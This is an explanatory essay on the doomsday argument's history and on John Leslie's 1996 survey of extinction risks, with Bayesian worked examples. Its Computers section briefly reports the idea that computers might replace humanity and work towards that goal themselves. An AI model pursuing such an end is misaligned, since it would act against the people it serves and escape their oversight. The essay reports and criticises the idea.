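# The doomsday argument's role in founding existential-risk studies

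## What the doomsday argument says, and how extinction was discussed before 1996

The doomsday argument is a piece of probabilistic reasoning about how long humanity will last. The reasoning is that, given the number of people who lived before us, humanity is likelier to die out soon than we would think from the known dangers alone. Physicists and philosophers developed the argument between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s and have disputed it since. Existential-risk studies, the research field on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, took shape soon afterwards, in the 2000s, and some of the people who had debated the doomsday argument helped to build the field. It is harder to settle whether the argument itself contributed to the field's founding.

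### From urns to birth ranks

In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the case of two urns that look alike. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 in each urn. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin, draws a ball from it at random, and gets number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn, so the draw favours the ten-ball urn by 100,000 to 1 and raises its probability from 50 to 99.999 per cent.

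The doomsday argument treats a person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births, like the number on the ball. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who first thought of the argument, puts the rank of someone alive today at about 100 billion, and *Doomsday Revisited* (Carter 2022) estimates that about ten times as many people have lived as are living now. Bostrom uses a rank of 60 billion, but the difference does not affect the calculation. The argument compares two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live. Under Doom Soon, the total is 200 billion, and about half of them have already lived. Under Doom Late, the total is 200 trillion, and everyone alive today is among the first 0.05%. A rank as low as ours would be much less surprising if the total were small, just as a low-numbered ball would be much less surprising if the urn were small.

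Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form, with r for the birth rank, it reads:

P(Soon | r) / P(Late | r) = [P(Soon) / P(Late)] × [P(r | Soon) / P(r | Late)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, meaning whatever one believed from ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and the rest before thinking about birth ranks. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable this rank is on one hypothesis than on the other. If every rank from first to last is equally probable, any particular rank has a probability of 1 in 200 billion on Doom Soon and 1 in 200 trillion on Doom Late, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000. Give Doom Soon a prior of 5 per cent, and the odds after taking the birth rank into account are:

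(5/95) × 1,000 ≈ 52.6

Odds of 52.6 to 1 amount to a probability of about 98 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the figures. A prior of 1 per cent for Doom Soon gives a posterior probability of 91 per cent, while a prior of one in a thousand gives only 50. If Doom Late meant 2 trillion people instead of 200 trillion, the likelihood ratio would fall to 10, and a 5 per cent prior would rise to about 34 per cent. The argument therefore counts most strongly against the futures with the most people. Doom Soon could also be centuries away. With 12 billion people living 80 years each, the figures Bostrom uses, there are about 150 million births a year, so the remaining 100 billion people would take more than six centuries to be born. The philosopher John Leslie, the argument's most persistent advocate, stresses that it only shifts probabilities, so someone who starts out sure enough of a long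 future can end up still fairly sure of it.

### Who thought of it

Carter put the argument forward at a meeting in Cambridge in the early 1980s but did not publish it. *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter, 1983), which often gets the credit, is instead about the errors people make when they forget how their evidence reached them. If something is eating the wheat in a barn and a mousetrap catches a mouse, that is no evidence for mice over rats, since the trap could not have held a rat. Similarly, observers can only find themselves in places where observers can live. Bostrom calls this kind of bias an observation selection effect. Carter comes closest to doomsday in print in the discussion at the end of the paper, where he remarks that one might well apply the anthropic principle to a man-made ecological disaster.

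Leslie heard of Carter's idea through the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 was the first to explain it clearly in print. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III independently developed a version and published it in *Nature* in 1993.

Carter's first version was more alarming than his later one. He had assumed that population always doubled at the same pace, which would make the dead about as numerous as the living and put the expected end a few generations away. United Nations estimates then showed him that the doubling time had been halving with each doubling. There had been about ten doublings, with something like ten billion people involved in each, which gives his total of 100 billion. He now expects roughly as many lives again in the future, which could mean a few crowded generations or a small population lasting a very long time. He finds some comfort in this for people worried about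 a third world war, since its victims would be a minority of the future lives one ought to expect. The formula is less reassuring, because a likelihood of 1 over the total number of births favours an end tomorrow over an end after another 100 billion births, though only by two to one.

Gott reasoned from durations. If you come upon something at a random moment in its life, then with 95 per cent probability its remaining life is between a thirty-ninth of its past life and 39 times it. Our species is about 200,000 years old, so Gott gave it between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. He uses no prior estimate of the dangers, and Bostrom counts this as the fatal flaw, because we do know things about them. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) restates Gott's reasoning with a prior. It takes the prior probability of a total of N humans to be proportional to 1/N, so that every order of magnitude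 is equally likely, and treats each birth rank up to N as equally likely too. The chance that the total exceeds twenty times one's own rank is then one in twenty. For a rank of 100 billion, there is a 95 per cent probability that the total is below 2 trillion.

### Two assumptions about one's own existence

The step from urns to people needs a defence because nobody drew us at random. The argument's premise is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from a set of actual observers, called your reference class. Bostrom calls this the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. It does not require that any lottery took place before you were born. The figures of 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion in the calculation above depend on it.

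There is a rival way to think about it. The self-indication assumption, or SIA, tells you to treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Doom Late contains 1,000 times as many people as Doom Soon, so SIA multiplies the odds by 1,000 in the other direction:

(5/95) × 1,000 × (1/1,000) = 5/95

This is 5 per cent again, the starting figure. The two adjustments cancel exactly for any totals, because SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by its total population and the birth rank then divides it by the same number. The cosmologist Ken Olum gives the algebra in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) and credits the idea to the philosopher Dennis Dieks. Kopf, Krtous and Page had an earlier form of it in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (1994).

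Much depends on whether to accept the self-indication assumption (SIA), and Olum illustrates the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom start at fifty-fifty and conclude that the probability of heads is 99 per cent. Olum starts at 99 per cent for tails, because a thousand possible people would be right to think tails and only ten would be right to think heads, and he ends at fifty-fifty.

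He then compares two ways of running the coin toss as a real experiment. If the experimenter picks her ten or thousand subjects at random from a huge pool, the fact that she picked you is good evidence for tails, and everyone agrees with Olum's answer. If she promised you a place however the coin landed, everyone agrees with Leslie's. They disagree about which experiment being born resembles. Olum says the first, because only a few subjects could have had such a promise, while in God's version everybody is in the same position. He also argues that his view avoids a discontinuity. Suppose tails always produces ten billion people and heads produces some smaller number. On the Leslie and Bostrom view, the initial probability of heads is one half whether heads produces a thousand people, ten, or one, but jumps to zero if heads produces nobody. With SIA, it falls smoothly to zero as the number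 of people heads produces shrinks.

This seems to be a drawback of rejecting SIA. Bostrom rejects it anyway, because he thinks it would let a person settle how many observers the universe contains just by noticing that he exists.

The reference class also causes trouble for anyone who relies on SSA alone. Olum changes the coin toss so that tails produces 990 chimpanzees in addition to the ten humans. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong in your reference class, you should be nearly certain of heads, and if they do not, you should be at fifty-fifty. The answer therefore depends on the mental abilities of chimpanzees, even though you already know you are not one. The doomsday calculation has a similar difficulty with future beings. Bostrom lists posthumans and superintelligent computers among the borderline cases. If they do not count, a future in which humans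 gradually turn into something else counts as Doom Soon, even though the change kills no one.

The jump from 5 to 98 per cent therefore requires accepting SSA, rejecting SIA, and taking all humans, or something close to that, as the reference class.

### Extinction before 1996

Stories of the world's end are as old as writing, but in nearly all of them somebody survives, on Earth or in an afterlife. Beard and Torres's history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), traces the idea of a final, natural human extinction back only to the nineteenth century. Scientists first had to accept that species could die out, which the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed from mammoth and mastodon bones, and then, after Darwin, that humans were one species among others. Novelists took up the subject early. In Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), a plague kills everyone but the narrator.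 Until the second half of the twentieth century, however, there was no agreement that anything could cause human extinction except the slow running down of the universe.

Nuclear weapons were one possible cause of human extinction. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later its cover carried the Doomsday Clock, which is unrelated to the doomsday argument. People at the *Bulletin* move the clock's hands when they judge that the danger has changed. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists issued the Russell-Einstein manifesto, warning that "a war with H-bombs might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared fallout, and one of them, Hermann Muller, had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides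 of the Cold War met and did background work for several arms-control treaties.

By the early 1980s, people feared that nuclear war could cause extinction in a new way. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, and harvests would fail around the world. The atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named this nuclear winter. The astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a model of it in *Science*, and Sagan described it for the general public in *Parade* magazine in October 1983, writing that there seemed to be a real possibility of human extinction. The idea drew partly on a 1980 proposal by Luis and Walter Alvarez that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs in much the same way, with dust rather than soot blocking the sunlight.

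In *The Fate of the Earth*, written for *The New Yorker*, the journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born. He argued that uncertainty about whether a nuclear war would cause human extinction did not justify taking the risk.

Environmental writers issued their own warnings. Rachel Carson, in *Silent Spring* (1962), set chemical contamination beside nuclear war as the central problem of the age. Paul and Anne Ehrlich forecast mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968). The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) combined population, industry, pollution, food and resources in a single model, but it projected an end to growth within a century, a disaster far short of extinction.

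Most of these writers considered one danger at a time. Beard and Torres describe the usual pattern as a simple causal chain that begins with a single shock, for instance from nuclear war to firestorms to soot to famine. This approach is natural for specialists, who write about the dangers they understand, and it is good for campaigning. But it does not produce an overall probability that humanity will end, which the doomsday calculation needs as its prior. The 5 per cent in the example has to come from someone who has looked at all the dangers and combined their probabilities.

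Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was the first non-fiction book to classify and explore the whole range of possible disasters, according to Beard and Bronson's *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (2023). Asimov arranged the disasters from largest to smallest, starting with the end of the universe, followed by the death of the Sun, the ruin of the Earth, the loss of human life, and the loss of civilisation alone.

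The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how bad extinction would be, whatever its cause. In the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite. He reasoned that the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so if humanity survives, its history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Sagan made the same point by estimating that 500 trillion people are yet to come if humanity lasts another ten million years.

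Parfit and the doomsday argument both start from the idea that human history so far may be only a tiny fraction of the whole. Parfit took this to show how much we would lose by going extinct, while Carter and Leslie took it as a reason to doubt that the long future will happen. The longer and more populous the imagined future, the stronger their doubt. Anyone who cares about extinction on Parfit's grounds has some reason to want the doomsday argument refuted.

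### What "founding" could mean

Beard and Torres do not mention Carter or Gott in their account of the years before the field formed, which runs from Byron's comets to the threats scientists had listed by the early 2000s. They name Leslie and the cosmologist Martin Rees as the two people who contributed most notably to the field's foundation, but Leslie's favourite argument, the doomsday argument, may not have been part of his contribution.

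The doomsday argument may have motivated people to study extinction. A calculation that raises the estimated risk of extinction from 5 per cent to 98 could well lead a philosopher to start reading about pandemics, and Leslie hoped that readers who came to see the danger as greater would do more to reduce it, for example by pressing for nuclear disarmament or a watch for incoming meteors. The argument may instead have given the field a method, the habit of asking what observers could have seen before drawing conclusions from what they did see. That habit goes back to Carter's mousetrap and would survive even if the doomsday argument were refuted. Or people may have used the argument as evidence that extinction is more probable than asteroid counts and war scenarios suggest.

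The doomsday argument may have given a researcher a motive, a method or evidence without giving her all three. Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) gets no evidence about extinction from her birth rank, but she may still have taken up the subject because of the argument. Researchers' accounts of how they came to the subject bear on motive, and the techniques in their papers bear on method. To find out whether they treated the argument as evidence, one has to check whether their published probabilities of extinction include the doomsday shift.

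## Leslie's survey of extinction risks in The End of the World (1996)

John Leslie was a professor of philosophy at the University of Guelph in Ontario when he published *The End of the World: The Science and Ethics of Human Extinction*. The doomsday argument takes up only two of the book's seven chapters. Leslie surveys the dangers in the first two chapters, "War, Pollution, Disease" and "Other Dangers". Chapter 3 is about judging the risks, and in chapter 4 he asks why anyone should want to prolong human history. He explains the doomsday argument in chapter 5 and tests it in chapter 6, and the last chapter is about the prisoner's dilemma and nuclear revenge. The dangers don't depend on the doomsday argument, so a reader can take the survey seriously and reject the argument, as at least two of Leslie's early reviewers did.

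The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell copied out Leslie's list of dangers in his *Times Higher Education* review, "Apocalypse sooner or later" (1996). Leslie sorts the dangers by how familiar they are and where they come from.

| Group | Dangers |
|---|---|
| Well recognised | Nuclear, biological and chemical war; loss of the ozone layer; the greenhouse effect; poisoning by pollution; disease |
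| Often unrecognised, natural | Volcanoes; asteroids and comets; an extreme ice age if the solar system passed through an interstellar cloud; a nearby supernova; other huge explosions in space; the unpredictable breakdown of a complex system; "something-we-know-not-what" |
| Often unrecognised, man-made | Unwillingness to have children; genetic engineering; nanotechnology; computers; the failure of some other technology, perhaps in farming, that people could no longer live without; a new big bang in a laboratory; a phase transition that destroys everything; attack by extraterrestrials; "something-we-know-not-what" |
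| From philosophy | Threats connected with religions; Schopenhauer's pessimism; negative utilitarianism; the prisoner's dilemma |

Leslie oddly lists extraterrestrials among the man-made disasters. He includes an unknown danger twice, which is sensible because the list is meant to support an overall estimate and humanity could die of something nobody has thought of.

### War, pollution and disease

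In *The end is nigh*, a magazine article published a month before the book was due, Leslie (1996) briefly argued that the end of the Cold War had not removed the danger of nuclear war. He wrote that the bombs remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, poor nations were starting to acquire them, and accidental war might be likelier than ever. The book covers false alarms in military detection systems, and John Allemang, in his Quill and Quire review *The End of the World* (1996), found this material detailed and up to date.

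Leslie thought that genetic engineering had made biological war comparably threatening. A laboratory could splice genes to make, in effect, a new disease, and an army could spread it as an aerosol. An attacker who had vaccinated its own people would have less reason to hold back, and if the vaccine failed, they would die too.

By the time he wrote *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), Leslie considered biological war the most likely cause of early extinction. A single bottle filled with tiny beads could by then produce as many viruses as a large factory once did. According to Leslie, experiments going back to 1948 had shown that a few aircraft spraying a disease such as smallpox could infect almost everyone in Britain. Australian researchers had recently created, by mistake, a mousepox that killed every mouse it infected. Infecting Britain would still fall far short of killing everyone on Earth,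 and Leslie's case depends as much on human behaviour as on the germs. He imagined a losing nation willing to risk everybody's death, or terrorists who threatened to kill everyone and then did so when governments refused their demands.

It is harder to see how pollution could cause extinction. Bracewell objected that however badly chemicals poisoned the industrial world, people could carry on in thinly populated regions. Leslie answered that some effects of pollution are global. Loss of the ozone layer is the clearest case, because people can protect their own skin from ultraviolet light but, as he put it, nobody can cover the world's plants and animals with sunburn cream. He worried most about phytoplankton, the drifting microscopic plants on which much ocean life depends.

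In Leslie's greenhouse scenario, carbon dioxide warms the land and the shallow seas over the continental shelves, which then release methane. Molecule for molecule, methane warms the planet about 30 times as strongly as carbon dioxide, so the release causes further warming, which releases more methane. In 2002 he added that heat could kill vegetation, and that the bare land left behind would heat up faster and kill more. He accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, of neglecting worst cases to reach a consensus that would move politicians. For the very worst case he quoted the scientist James Lovelock, who had written that the Earth could heat almost to the boiling point of water. Leslie put no number on the chance of this, saying only that numerous climatologists thought there was a large chance of a runaway if emissions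 went uncut. He also suggested that warming, ozone loss, chemical poisoning, habitat destruction and farming's dependence on a few species might together lead to environmental collapse.

Leslie relied on animal comparisons for disease. Myxomatosis, a rabbit virus, killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits when it first reached Australia. Visna, a sheep virus related to the one that causes AIDS, spreads by coughing, and he asked how lucky we are that AIDS does not. Crowded cities breed new strains, which travellers carry round the world. The rabbit example is weaker than it looks, because the same death rate among the 5.7 billion people alive in 1996 would have left more than 11 million survivors. That would be a worse disaster than Parfit's war that kills 99 per cent, but it would not be extinction.

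### Impacts, accelerators and things that copy themselves

Leslie gave natural disasters less space, at least according to the lawyer John Reilly, who wrote in *The Long View* that the book covers asteroids only briefly (Reilly 1998). An asteroid impact could wipe us out as one did the dinosaurs. A nearby supernova could kill us by destroying the ozone layer, as industrial gases could.

Leslie was more interested in high-energy physics. Some scientists had earlier asked whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but according to Beard and Torres, they quickly dismissed the worry. Leslie discussed two newer worries of this sort, both involving particle accelerators.

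One risk Leslie surveyed involves quark matter, which would be a denser substance in which quarks are no longer grouped into protons and neutrons. A particle accelerator might produce a small lump of it that converted whatever it touched into more quark matter until it had consumed the Earth. Most physicists expected quark matter to repel ordinary matter, which would prevent this, but Leslie thought nobody could yet be sure.

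The other disaster involves the vacuum. Physicists think that apparently empty space may be filled with fields that have the same strength everywhere and determine the properties of every atom. We would not notice them. Such a field might be metastable, like a ball that rests in a hollow on a hillside until something knocks it out. A violent enough collision might dislodge the field in one tiny region, which would become a bubble expanding at nearly the speed of light and destroying everything in its way. Humanity would survive most of Leslie's other disasters if it had spread to other stars, but this bubble would overtake the spaceships.

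Leslie doubted the usual argument that accelerators are safe because similar collisions happen in nature and we are still here. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike the Earth and one another all the time, some with as much energy as a rifle bullet. His reasons for doubt differed in the two cases. With quark matter, he was concerned about where the collisions happen. Cosmic rays hit the upper atmosphere, where any lump they made would be minuscule and surrounded by thin air, so it might decay before touching enough matter to grow. Our survival would therefore not show that a lump made at ground level was harmless.

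Leslie accepted, up to a limit, the argument that cosmic rays show particle accelerators won't trigger vacuum decay. Cosmic ray collisions show that the energies they reach are safe, and in 2002 he estimated that accelerators fell short of those energies by a factor of perhaps several million. But the collisions are no evidence about higher energies, which experimenters might eventually reach. The physicist Steven Weinberg had discussed using lasers to give single particles the Planck energy, which is roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol and far more than any known cosmic ray carries. The astronomer Martin Rees had called for caution with such experiments, enforced if necessary, and Leslie wanted it enforced.

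Both replies are claims about physics and use neither the doomsday argument nor any other reasoning about observers. Leslie admitted that the vacuum danger might be illusory, since the fields may not exist or may be perfectly stable. Reilly thought it was clearly illusory. Leslie's case for caution does not require the danger to be likely, because he doubted that anything short of running the experiment could prove it safe.

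Two more disasters depend, like quark matter, on something small that multiplies. In the "green scum" case, genetic engineers produce an organism for farming that reproduces well enough to choke out everything else. In the "grey goo" case, the danger comes from nanotechnology, the use of tiny machines that can make many things, including copies of themselves. Leslie thought grey goo was probably two or three centuries away. Because all three multiply, a laboratory accident that produced only the first lump of quark matter, organism or machine could threaten the whole planet.

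Humanity could also die out without any accident, if people had too few children. Leslie calculated that at Germany's birth rate the human race would be extinct by 2400, which seems too early. Even if each generation were half the size of the one before, 5.7 billion people would shrink to about 87,000 after sixteen generations of 25 years, and Germany's birth rate implied a slower decline. But the danger may be real over a longer period, and it matters to Leslie's ethics because nobody has to be killed for it to happen.

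### Computers

Leslie thought full-sized computers were the main technological threat of the near future, ahead of the miniature ones in nanotechnology. His first worry in the 1996 article was that computers might fail. They controlled nuclear weapons to an extent the public did not know, and they ran increasingly important information systems that might break down catastrophically.

The philosopher Quentin Smith criticised this part of the survey and recorded Leslie's private reply in *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (Smith 1998). Leslie pointed to press reports about the millennium bug, the expected failure, when 1999 became 2000, of computers that stored years as two digits. The most extreme forecasts were that 45,000 mainframes would crash and whole societies would be paralysed, and the US Defense Department had warned that some weapon systems could run out of control. None of this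 happened. The forecasts were also poor evidence for extinction, since people can survive in a paralysed society. Only a failure that started a nuclear war would make them relevant to Leslie's subject.

Leslie also worried that computers might replace humanity. People working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the twenty-first century. Several of them thought it might then be good if computers replaced all humans, because computers could be happier, longer-lived and cleverer. Leslie wrote that at least one expert had announced he was working towards this, and that the computers might soon be working towards it themselves.

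The idea that machines might supplant us was not new. Beard and Torres trace the first mention of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines to Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin Amongst the Machines*. Leslie's version stands out for the role of human opinion in it. The danger he describes most fully comes from researchers who have considered the end of humanity and approve of it. He gives one sentence to computers pursuing the same goal, and he doesn't explain in the article why they would want to or how they would manage it.

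The researchers say that replacing humans with computers would be an improvement because the computers' lives would be better than ours. Leslie replies that it is far from clear that a computer, however smart, would ever be truly conscious. If it were not, it could not be happy or have a life worth living, and replacing everyone with such machines would leave a world with intelligent behaviour but nobody to enjoy it. Leslie does not claim to know that computers could never be conscious, but he needs only doubt, which is a strong reason against an irreversible replacement. Someone confident that the machines would be conscious could still disagree with him, and would then have to argue about whether it matters that the future belongs to humans in particular.

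### Philosophy as a danger

Leslie suspected that bad philosophy lay behind the wish for replacement, and he was sure that it lay behind indifference to extinction. He had in mind philosophers who regard ethics simply as a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people exist. They distinguish actual people from merely possible ones, who would live in the future if nothing prevented it. On their view, somebody who never exists cannot have a right to be born. If we destroyed the ozone layer and everybody died, we would wrong the people we killed, but not the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries.

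If birth rates fell to zero because everybody freely decided not to have children, the human race would end without anyone being killed or any promise being broken. An ethics concerned only with conflicts between actual people gives little reason to object. Leslie called such doctrines a further threat to our survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers".

Reilly thought the treatment of ethics was by far the most valuable part of the book. He describes Leslie's attack on John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* bases a just society on fairness. Fairness requires us to treat people equally, but Leslie objected that it creates no particular duty to increase people's overall well-being, and so gives no reason to think a large population better than a small one, or even better than none. Reilly describes Leslie's own ethics as utilitarian. On a utilitarian view, a birth can be good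 even if nobody has a right to be born. If happy lives are valuable, a world that contains them is better than an empty one, and we have a reason to keep it going even though people who were never born could not complain if we let it end.

Leslie's list also includes negative utilitarianism, which holds that reducing suffering is what matters. Any human population will include some unhappy people, so some philosophers conclude that it would be better to have no population at all. Leslie connected this view to the religious debate over whether a benevolent God made the universe. Knutsson (2016), in *How Could an Empty World Be Better than a Populated One?*, quotes him as saying that philosophers in that debate regularly observe that the universe's misery might make it "an ethical disaster". Anyone who would let humanity die out because future societies will be less than blissful is similarly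 judging whether an imperfect world is worth having.

Leslie claimed that scores of professional philosophers recognised no moral call to keep humanity in existence. Knutsson gives examples that support this claim. In 1978 the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström wrote that it made no great difference whether ten or a hundred completely happy generations came after us, but a substantial difference if they were unhappy. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright replied to Leslie that he did not find it "scandalous" that a philosopher could not say humanity's survival is good. But not all philosophers had been indifferent. Beard and Torres record that John Somerville founded International Philosophers for the Prevention of Nuclear Omnicide in 1983.

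Torbjörn Tännsjö (1997), in *Doom soon?*, was broadly sympathetic to Leslie but did not find the doomsday argument convincing. He also complained that Leslie had neglected the repugnant conclusion, Parfit's name for a difficulty in theories that rank populations by their total well-being. These theories prefer a vast population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are excellent, because a little well-being in each of an enormous number of lives can add up to more than great happiness in a few. The objection applies to a utilitarian who thinks more happy people are always better. It does less damage to the case against extinction, which needs only the weaker claim that some populated worlds are better than an empty one.

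Knutsson's own, more fundamental objection is that a longer human history also gives people more time to create a future much worse than emptiness, for example under a tyrannical world government. He concludes that avoiding extreme suffering should come before survival. To answer this, Leslie would have to show that a good future is likely, not just possible.

Leslie's list also includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Nations deciding whether to cut pollution or give up weapons can face this dilemma, and a philosopher who tells them that refusing is the only rational choice is giving them dangerous advice. Nuclear revenge involves a similar conflict between reasoning and outcome. Threatening to retaliate may prevent an attack, but once the attack has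 come, carrying out the threat only adds to the dead and could turn a catastrophe into extinction.

### Was it the first survey?

Routledge advertised Leslie's *The End of the World* as "the first comprehensive survey" of potential catastrophes, but it was not the first, since Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* had appeared 17 years earlier. Asimov's range was wider in one respect, because he included the end of the universe and the death of the Sun. Leslie lists neither, which fits his focus mainly on the next five centuries.

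Some of Leslie's dangers were new because the ideas behind them were new. Physicists began asking whether accelerators could upset the vacuum in the early 1980s, and the engineer Eric Drexler made grey goo famous in 1986. Doctors did not yet know about AIDS when Asimov wrote, and it was AIDS that gave force to Leslie's question about a disease spread by coughing. The philosophical dangers are Leslie's most distinctive addition. Asimov sorted disasters by how much they would destroy, which left no obvious place for a doctrine that might stop people from trying to prevent them.

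Reviewers disagreed about the quality of the survey. Bracewell thought the two chapters on dangers "a substantial resource", with references that readers could follow up. Reilly found most of the material derivative and complained that Leslie had piled up scenarios without much attention to order or plausibility. Both descriptions could be accurate. Later researchers found the book useful, and Bostrom (2009) counted it among three serious recent books on existential risk.

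Leslie also wanted to estimate the chance that any of these dangers would end humanity. Bracewell was disappointed that Leslie did not calculate it from the separate risks. Leslie's stated reason was that the total could not exceed 100 per cent, but this is a problem only if one adds the risks together. Twenty dangers of 6 per cent each add up to 120 per cent, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71 per cent.

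Bracewell was right that a method exists, but its result would have been only as reliable as Leslie's figures, and he had no measured probability for a vacuum disaster or an engineered plague. The dangers are also not independent, since Leslie thought that a polluted, collapsing environment could increase the temptation to go to war. His "guesstimate" for the risk of extinction within five centuries was about 5 per cent, before the doomsday argument led him to raise it to 40 per cent.

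## How Leslie used the argument to raise his estimate of extinction (1996 to 1999)

Leslie based his guess of about 5 per cent on his survey of the dangers, then applied the doomsday argument to it. Bostrom writes in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, that people who accept the argument should start from the same empirical assessment of the threats as people who reject it.

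Leslie gave two different figures for the risk of extinction after applying the argument. In his article of February 1996, he wrote that humans might have little more than a half chance of surviving the next 500 years, and he put the risk of extinction at 40 per cent. His book came out a month later, and Bracewell's *Times Higher Education* review quotes it as calling the probability of survival "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves 30 per cent for extinction. Smith also gives 30 per cent, and reports Leslie's private explanation that the argument had raised his estimate from 5 per cent.

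The two figures may be consistent, since "perhaps as high as 70 per cent" sounds like an upper limit on the chance of survival, and the article's 60 per cent falls below it. But Smith treats 30 per cent as the estimate itself, so Leslie may have changed his mind or rounded differently.

### How large a shift the argument calls for

Bayes's rule shows how strong Leslie must have taken the evidence of birth rank to be. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 5 to 95, and 40 per cent is odds of 40 to 60. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio that leads from one to the other:

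(40/60) ÷ (5/95) ≈ 12.7

The article's estimate assumes that our birth rank is about 12.7 times more probable if humanity dies out early than if it lasts, while the book's estimate of 30 per cent requires a ratio of only 8.1.

Leslie's own illustration supports a far larger number. He wrote that, because of the population explosion, roughly one in ten of all humans born so far are alive now. If humanity died out during the next century, we would have lived at a fairly ordinary time. If it survived for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we did, and if it colonised the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million. He compared this with a universe in which 100,000 technological civilisations of similar size will evolve. One of them has to be the earliest, but if everybody believed they lived in it, only about one person in 100,000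 would be right.

Dividing one in ten by one in 10,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000, which raises a probability of 5 per cent to 98 per cent. In *The Long View*, Reilly reports a lottery example from the book in which the probability also rises by more than Leslie's estimate did. You think it 98 per cent likely that 1,000 people have entered and 2 per cent likely that only ten have, and then your ticket is one of the first three drawn. The chance of that is 3 in 10 with ten entrants and 3 in 1,000 with a thousand, so the likelihood ratio is 100, and the probability that only ten people entered rises from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

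| Likelihood ratio | Where it comes from | What 5 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | Implied by the book's estimate | 30 per cent |
| 12.7 | Implied by the article's estimate | 40 per cent |
| 100 | The lottery example | 84 per cent |
| 1,000 | One in ten against one in 10,000 | 98 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | One in ten against one in ten million | 99.998 per cent |

A ratio of 12.7 would be right if long survival meant a total of about 1.3 trillion people, compared with the 100 billion born so far. At 150 million births a year, the last of them would be born about 8,000 years from now. But Reilly says Leslie had high hopes of humanity spreading through the galaxy, which would raise the ratio by many orders of magnitude.

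The estimate also covers five centuries, whereas the illustration has humanity dying out within one, but this makes little difference. Five centuries at 150 million births a year would add 75 billion people, so extinction at the end of the period would make the total 175 billion instead of 100 billion. The ratio would fall from 1,000 to about 570, and the result from 98 per cent to 97.

Almost all of this comes from the far future, which Leslie sometimes played down. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* quotes a passage in which he says that the argument gives an important warning even if we consider only the next few centuries, because they would be heavily populated if no disaster struck. On the same birth figures, that warning would be slight. If we compare extinction tomorrow with survival for five centuries, and ignore everybody born later, the totals are 100 billion and 175 billion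 births. The ratio is at most 1.75, which raises a 5 per cent estimate of extinction to about 8 per cent. Leslie's 40 per cent is far more than the next few centuries would give and far less than the whole future would give, so he must have had some other reason for stopping at that figure.

### A total that may not exist yet

Leslie told Smith that he kept his estimate down to 30 per cent because he believed the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent.

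Indeterminism matters because the total number of humans, unlike the number of balls in an urn, may not be settled yet. The urn is filled before you draw, so your ball is evidence about how many it holds. In a deterministic world, the present state of things and the laws of nature already settle how many people will ever be born, even though nobody knows the number. In an indeterministic world, some events, such as the decay of a particular radioactive atom, have no cause that makes them inevitable. Whether a virus mutates dangerously in the year 2300 may depend on events like that, and if so, there is not yet a total for our birth rank to be evidence about.

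Leslie (1997), in *Observer-relative chances and the doomsday argument*, admitted that indeterminism weakens the argument, because there may be no suitably guaranteed "fact of the matter" about how many humans will ever have existed. He thought the argument would keep some force even in an indeterministic world, where it can still warn us against believing that a long future "is as good as determined". Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, repeated that people who accept even this weakened form will be more reluctant to believe that humans will survive for very long, but he concluded that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries.

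The reservation explains why his estimate is below 98 per cent. It is harder to say whether it justifies 40. One simple way to test it is to suppose that there is some probability that the total is as good as settled, in which case the argument applies in full, and that otherwise it has no force. In the first case the risk is 98 per cent and in the second it stays at 5. If you give a probability of 38 per cent to the total being settled, the overall risk is:

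0.38 × 98 + 0.62 × 5 ≈ 40 per cent

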